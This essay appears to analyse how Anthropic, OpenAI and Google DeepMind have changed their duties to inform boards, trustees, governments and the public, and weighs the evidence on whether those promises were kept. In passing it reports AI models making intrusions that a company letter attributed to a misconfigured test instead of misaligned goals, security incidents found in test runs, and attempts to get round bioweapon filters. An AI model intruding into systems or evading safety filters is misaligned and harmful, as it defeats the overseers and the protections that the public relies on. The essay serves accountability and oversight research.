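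Google's promise to governments has changed less. Version 2.0 of its framework, from early 2025, already contained the promise in similar wording, and Google did not extend it to the Tracked Capability Levels it added in April 2026.

### The changes side by side

The table compares selected duties in an earlier version with their closest successors.

| Developer and duty | Earlier version | Current version | Result |
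|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: give the board and LTBT the evidence on a model | 2.2: before deployment goes ahead | 3.4: after executives approve a Risk Report | Weakened on timing, strengthened on content |
| Anthropic: report on how it is carrying out the policy | 1.0: quarterly, to the board and LTBT | 3.4: "regular" briefings on risk, to the LTBT | Weakened |
| Anthropic: tell the board about reported violations | 2.2: "regularly", for substantial cases | 3.4: quarterly, for all reports | Strengthened |
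| Anthropic: involve the LTBT in choosing outside reviewers | 3.0: consultation | 3.4: approval | Strengthened |
| Anthropic: notify the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 | 2.2: "will" | None | Removed |
| Anthropic: share test details on unreleased models | 2.2: "likely", with the US government | 3.4: with the public, within 30 days, for some internal models | Removed for the government, strengthened for the public |
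| Anthropic: exchange safety information with other labs | 1.0: once it has ASL-3 models | None | Removed |
| Anthropic: record the results of cyber tests | 2.2: alongside Capability Reports | Separate framework for California | Moved, at least in part |
| Anthropic: publish evidence on risk | 2.2: summaries at deployment | 3.4: Risk Reports every three to six months | Strengthened |
| Anthropic: publish information on reported violations | 2.2: "will", periodically | 3.4: "may", if confirmed and serious | Weakened |
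| Anthropic: show staff the fullest reports | 2.2: a subset, with minimal redactions | 3.4: at least 200, without redactions | Strengthened |
| Anthropic: publish a revised policy | 2.2: before it takes effect | 3.4: on or before the effective date | Slightly weakened |
| OpenAI: report to the SAG | 2023: regularly | 2025: on each covered model | Weakened between deployments |
| OpenAI: publish current risk levels | 2023: Scorecard, regularly updated | 2025: test results for major deployments | Weakened |
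| Google DeepMind: inform governments of an unmitigated risk | 2.0: to aid "the development of safe AI" | 3.1: to make frontier AI safer | Kept |

### Which way the duties have moved

The duties differ so much in importance that counting the changes would be misleading. The clearest pattern is at Anthropic, which has replaced private notices about particular events with public documents on a schedule. The public and the staff now receive more. The board also receives more material, but often later. The trustees lost a quarterly report and then gained stronger rights, while Anthropic dropped its promise to notify the US government. OpenAI, by contrast, moved from regular internal reports towards reports on particular models, and has only recently added duties to inform the public.

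Anthropic said in its announcement that version 3.0 was meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It has a good case where public reporting is concerned, because outsiders can see whether a Risk Report is late but cannot check whether the company sent a confidential notice to an unnamed government office. A public document is also available to every government at once, including those that an American company would not have thought to contact.

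A less generous reading is that the company removed duties that applied at the most inconvenient times. A notice to the government or a file sent to the directors prompts questions while a launch is pending, whereas a report published two months later mostly prompts commentary.

The record supports parts of both readings. Anthropic is unlikely to have simply wanted less scrutiny, since it gave the trustees a veto over outside reviewers nine weeks after version 3.0 and promised to disclose its redactions. An early sceptic in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* doubted that the LTBT would be a meaningful check in practice. The new rights partly answer that doubt because briefings let trustees ask informed questions, but the trustees must still be willing to use their powers.

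But Anthropic could have published Risk Reports and also kept sending the directors its evidence before each major deployment. This would have taken little extra work, because the staff already have to gather most of that evidence for the system card. A short notice to the government would also have taken little work. Anthropic explained dropping its commitment to pause by arguing that one company can't act alone. That argument is weak here, because telling a director or an official about a model doesn't require a company to fall behind its competitors.

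### Who may change the rules

Anthropic has kept its 2023 rule that the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the LTBT. Consultation doesn't give the trustees a veto, but they hear of a proposed change before it takes effect. If Anthropic followed the rule in February 2026, the trustees had a chance to object to the removal of the government notice. At OpenAI, by contrast, the leadership can itself loosen the Preparedness Framework, which is meant to constrain the leadership.

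Anthropic's deadline for publishing changes is now slightly later. Under version 2.2, the company had to update the public text before any change took effect. Since version 3.0, it may publish the text on the day the change takes effect. The old rule didn't guarantee much notice either, since the company could have published the text the evening before. Both rules are stricter than California's, which allows publication up to 30 days after a change. A minimum of two weeks' notice, with an exception for emergencies, would be better than any of these rules.

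Revisions have also become much more frequent. Version 1.0 lasted almost 13 months. After version 3.0, Anthropic issued four revisions in 134 days, about one every five weeks. Frequent updates can be a good sign, because a company that corrects unclear wording quickly is less likely to exploit it. But Risk Reports come out only every three to six months, so the rules may change several times between reports. Anyone judging whether Anthropic kept a promise has to check which version was in force on the relevant date.

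A redline marks every word that has changed, which makes versions easier to compare. As of version 3.3, Anthropic's list of versions offered redlines for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, all fairly limited revisions. It offered none for 2.0 or 3.0, which changed the most and are where readers most need help. The omission is understandable, since a redline of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable.

Anthropic's change log covers version 3.0 of its safety framework in less detail than version 2.0. For version 2.0, it describes eleven changes under separate headings, usually with reasons. The entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, which call the new text a comprehensive rewrite and refer readers to the announcement. Anthropic's own rule requires it to record the differences from the previous version in the log. Linking to a summary barely satisfies that rule, particularly when the changes include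 dropping a promise to the government.

A company can also change what a duty means without revising the text. In version 2.2, Anthropic left unintended ambiguities to the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, but said it would aim to clarify them in the next update. Under version 3.4, the officer still makes such judgment calls, but the policy no longer includes the aim of clarifying them afterwards. Anthropic has still clarified several points since, including what it means by doubling the pace of AI progress. But because no rule requires these clarifications, outsiders can't know how many other interpretations the company has adopted without publishing them.

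Companies could publish a list of their duties to inform with each new version, showing what happened to every duty in the old one. Readers would then not have to work out most of the changes themselves. Anthropic's current policy contains a few dozen such duties at most, so one employee could probably compile the list in a day. The board should see it before approving the revision, because a director who reads only the new text is as likely as anyone else to miss what was removed.

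## Evidence on whether the promises were kept

The public usually cannot tell whether a company has carried out its duties to inform, because most notices go to directors, trustees or officials, who rarely publish them.

### What outsiders can check

A promise to publish is the easiest to check, because anyone can look at the date on the document. Checking a promise to tell a board or trust requires inside evidence, such as minutes or a dated statement from a director or trustee. For a promise to notify a government, either the developer or the government could give the date of the notice. US agencies also have to answer Freedom of Information Act requests, although they can withhold confidential business information.

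How reassuring it is to hear of no violations depends on how likely a violation is to become public. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a company broke a promise. The chance that it did so, given that nobody has reported it, is then:

if 90 percent of violations become public: (0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1 percent

if 20 percent become public: (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8.2 percent

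A lack of complaints is good evidence that a company published a public report but almost no evidence that it sent a private notice, because outsiders can easily spot only a missing report.

Some of the measures Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026, are easier for outsiders to check than others. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Mathur described a delay to pre-training. Customers would notice at once if Anthropic released a new model, but hardly anyone outside the company could tell if it began a training run in December.

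People with inside access can fill some of the gaps. In its current policy, Anthropic promises not to impose contracts that would discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. It also promises to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. A reviewer with access to emails and minutes could probably establish quickly whether the executives had sent a Risk Report to the trustees. But the policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the findings, and the review covers only procedure, so a badly argued report would pass if it was sent to the required people.

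### Anthropic's lapses under its first policy

Some of the clearest evidence of broken rules comes from Anthropic's own account. When it replaced its first policy in October 2024, the company listed four areas in which it had not met that policy's exact terms. It judged that all four had posed minimal risk.

The company finished its latest tests three days after the three-month interval ended. It said the delay had improved the tests by letting its teams draw out more of the model's capabilities. In response to the overrun, the new policy doubled the interval to six months.

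Some tests had also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic named two: chain-of-thought prompting, in which testers ask the model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and testers count the best one. Leaving out best-of-N can make a large difference. If a model solves a task in 10 percent of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

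1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent

Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and it began tracking such omissions systematically. Its new policy required testers to match the effort of likely attackers, but dropped the old figure of 1 percent for the computing power they should spend on this.

In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It dropped the figure and asked for informal estimates instead.

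In the remaining case, the most relevant to escalation, Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy. It considered the new tasks better but acknowledged that one could read the policy as requiring a formal update first. Under version 1.0, an update needed the board's approval, so on that reading the staff had changed the test without the required approval. Anthropic's account does not mention whether the board knew. Version 2.0 removed the ambiguity by no longer requiring the board to approve tests in advance.

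Anthropic deserves credit for the list, since outsiders could have discovered very little of it. But it came from the company's own review and appeared on the day the new rules took effect. Version 1.0 also required the Responsible Scaling Officer to report deficiencies to the board and the LTBT every quarter. If the officer did so, the board and the LTBT heard about the problems before the public did, but Anthropic's account doesn't cover this either.

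### Have the Risk Reports been on time?

Anthropic has so far met its six-month limit for publishing Risk Reports. The first accompanied version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The second appeared on August 14, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That was ten days before the deadline. The next report is due by February 14, 2027.

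The August report covered the period to July 15, exactly 30 days before publication, which is the longest gap the policy allows. Anthropic therefore kept the rule, but it had made the rule easier to keep by introducing that allowance on July 8, five weeks before publication.

Anthropic has also reported on its public safety goals, as it promised. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one goal as completed on October 6, 2026, 87 days ahead of its target date. The goal was to develop an in-house method that was at least as good at finding ways around the filters for chemical and biological weapons as all the participants in the company's bounty programme combined. The page preserves the goal's original wording, so readers can check whether Anthropic lowered it. Anthropic made the comparison itself, so readers have to take the result largely on trust.

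### Eleven months without filters

According to The Next Web, the August report also revealed that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on 133 million contractor conversations, roughly 400,000 a day, from May 2025 to April 2026. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this lapse. The Next Web considers it more serious than the finding most of the press led with, that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low.

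Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on how much it could trust the contractors. Since version 2.0, its ASL-3 standard had allowed lighter safeguards for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, as long as the company combined access controls with monitoring. Anthropic may have met the standard if it vetted the contractors and monitored them, but probably did not if they were a large and loosely supervised workforce.

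The current policy requires each Risk Report to discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one. Anthropic discussed this departure about four months after the filters came on. But its first Risk Report had appeared when the filters had been off for nine months. If nobody at the company had noticed the problem by then, the directors would not have known about it even if the executives had sent them that report promptly and in full.

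thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had been sceptical of these reports and was wrong. The August report ran to 186 pages and contained a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that in his view Anthropic did not have to disclose. His approval rested on the presumption that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". The contractor case supports that presumption a little, because it is the kind of thing a company would want to omit.

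### What outside reviewers confirmed

METR has seen some of the evidence withheld from the public. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted text and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. For the February 2026 report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five redacted passages, answers to more than two dozen questions and a draft of an internal review.

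Anthropic's policy requires it to seek critical feedback from its own staff, and METR's account shows that at least one such internal review was under way. The account does not show whether the executives then passed the feedback to the board and the LTBT.

METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving was harder for readers to check. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had "redacted a lot". He accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers go faster. That is a good reason to redact, and readers are still better off relying on METR than on Anthropic alone. But Anthropic invited the reviewers and decided what to redact, which limits their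 independence.

These reviews mostly concern how dangerous the models are. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the August report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Such a review could be entirely favourable even if the trustees had received the report two months late. Comparisons of frameworks, such as METR's count from December 2025, record what companies promised, not what they did.

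Anthropic's promise of outside review should soon become easier to check. Its policy requires such a review when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated research. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that the November 2, 2026 version of Anthropic's stock-market filing warned that the company might be approaching this threshold, and that the November 10 version treated the threshold as reached. Readers of the next Risk Report will be able to see whether an outside reviewer publishes comments and how long that takes.

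### Notices to governments

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether Anthropic kept its promise to notify the US government when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, 2025. Its policy updates page has an entry for May 14, 2025, but none about the activation or a notice to the government. This is weak evidence that no notice was given, because a log of policy changes is an unlikely place to record a message to an official. Anthropic also had a testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, so officials may well have known about the model already. A dated statement from Anthropic or the government about whether notice was given would settle the question.

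Google's promise would be hard to judge even with access to all the company's records. It applies only if Google itself finds an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, so an absence of notices might just mean that Google never made such a finding. The clause also doesn't commit Google to telling the public about any notice it gives, so it could have warned a government without anyone else knowing.

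On August 10, 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led a request for information about Anthropic's security incidents. His office complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully answered several questions, including one about which events it had disclosed to any government body, affected party or the public.

The letter also asked which models and what period Anthropic's search for incidents had covered. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents, or about one in every 47,000 runs. If it had left out another 100,000 similar runs, it would probably have missed about two more incidents. Without knowing what the search covered, officials can't tell whether the list of incidents is complete.

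A developer can also send a misleading notice. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate quoted by thezvi, criticized Anthropic over a letter it sent to Congress and later walked back. The company had attributed its models' intrusions to a misconfigured test, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". An official who relied on the letter would have worried about the test instead of the model.

### Evidence from courts and investigators

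The best evidence on whether OpenAI notified its board is Kolter's court testimony that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay. The testimony doesn't show that the committee heard about every model in time to act. OpenAI has also described the SAG's part in at least one named decision, citing the group's view of GPT-5.3-Codex when it denied breaking its framework.

California says its investigators also learned of far more incidents than OpenAI had reported publicly. If the lawsuit continues, the state may be able to obtain emails and minutes that show who knew about the incidents and when. The allegations are still untested, as is the watchdog complaint that OpenAI violated SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex.

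The laws are too new to have a long enforcement record, since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the European Commission could not demand information until August 2026. Much of the evidence may also stay confidential. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, so the public may not learn whether a company met its deadlines under SB 53.

The table sorts the main promises by what the public evidence shows.

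| Promise | Evidence, or what would settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Reports of February and August 2026 | Kept so far |
| Anthropic: report on its safety goals | Dated updates | Kept |
| Anthropic: seek internal feedback on Risk Reports | METR saw a draft internal review | Kept at least once |
| Anthropic, version 1.0: test every three months | The company's admission | Broken by three days |
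| Anthropic, version 1.0: build a sixfold buffer into tests | The company's admission | Broken in one domain |
| Anthropic, version 1.0: get the board's approval for policy updates | Agreement on whether changing the autonomy tasks counted as an update | Unclear |
| Anthropic: apply ASL-3 safeguards | How the company vetted and monitored its contractors | Unclear |
| Anthropic, version 2.2: notify the US government | A dated statement from either side | Unverifiable |
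| Anthropic: send Risk Reports and feedback to the board and LTBT | Minutes, a trustee's statement or a published compliance review | Unverifiable |
| OpenAI: have the SAG review models before deployment | OpenAI's statement on GPT-5.3-Codex | Kept at least once, by OpenAI's account |
| Google DeepMind: inform governments of an unmitigated risk | Google's risk findings and a government's confirmation | Unverifiable |

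Most of Anthropic's entries in the table exist because it made more specific promises than the other two companies and published more about how it carried them out, so the table does not show that Anthropic is the least reliable of the three. A company that made vague promises and published no review would have fewer entries and would look more reliable.

### Learning or retreat?

Anthropic concluded from its lapses in 2024 that it needed more flexible rules and a better process for tracking whether it followed them. The better tracking is clearly an improvement, but the flexibility is harder to judge, because a company can improve its compliance record just by relaxing the rules it breaks.

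One way to tell whether a rule change reflects learning or retreat is to ask whether the new rule would catch a worse case of the same lapse. The six-month interval would still catch a company that stopped testing for a year, so that change looks like learning, though the interval is generous. The change to the approval of tests does worse by this standard, because version 2.0 would not have required executives to ask the board before replacing a demanding autonomy test with a weak one.

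Companies can also withdraw a promise before it falls due, so there is no breach to record. According to the March 31, 2025 entry in the changelog of Anthropic's current policy, the company had decided not to maintain its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time 52 days later. The entry for the same date on its updates page mentions the replacement commitment but not the decision to drop the old one, so someone who read only that page would have thought the company had just added a commitment.

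GovAI makes the best case for relaxing rules in its analysis of version 3.0. According to GovAI, Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind its competitors, or kept the promise and relied on the clause about competitors, which would have given the company a reason to play down its contribution to the risk. GovAI thinks it was better to drop the promise, explain why and publish more, as Anthropic did. It also reports Anthropic's argument that the old rules discouraged the company from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because the consequences were so burdensome.

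The events of November 2026 fit that argument. Anthropic declared that its most serious threshold had been met, under a policy that required fairly little of it as a result. It might have hesitated if the declaration had forced it to stop. But it was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue companies that leave a serious risk out of a prospectus. It is hard to tell which mattered more.

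thezvi accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly and in advance, but he thinks a company still has to pay a price for abandoning promises that people relied on, even with a strong reason. He argues that the change made it harder for governments and other developers to trust later commitments. This seems right, and it applies to small procedural promises as well as to the promise to pause. An official who knows that a company may drop its duty to notify has to plan as if no notice will come.

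Companies could make their motives for changing a rule easier to judge by admitting that they broke it some time before they revise it. If Anthropic had disclosed its late tests and the methods missing from them when it found these problems, then revised the rules a few weeks later, outsiders could have commented on whether a three-day delay justified a longer interval between tests. The directors would also have had time to consider that question before approving the new policy.
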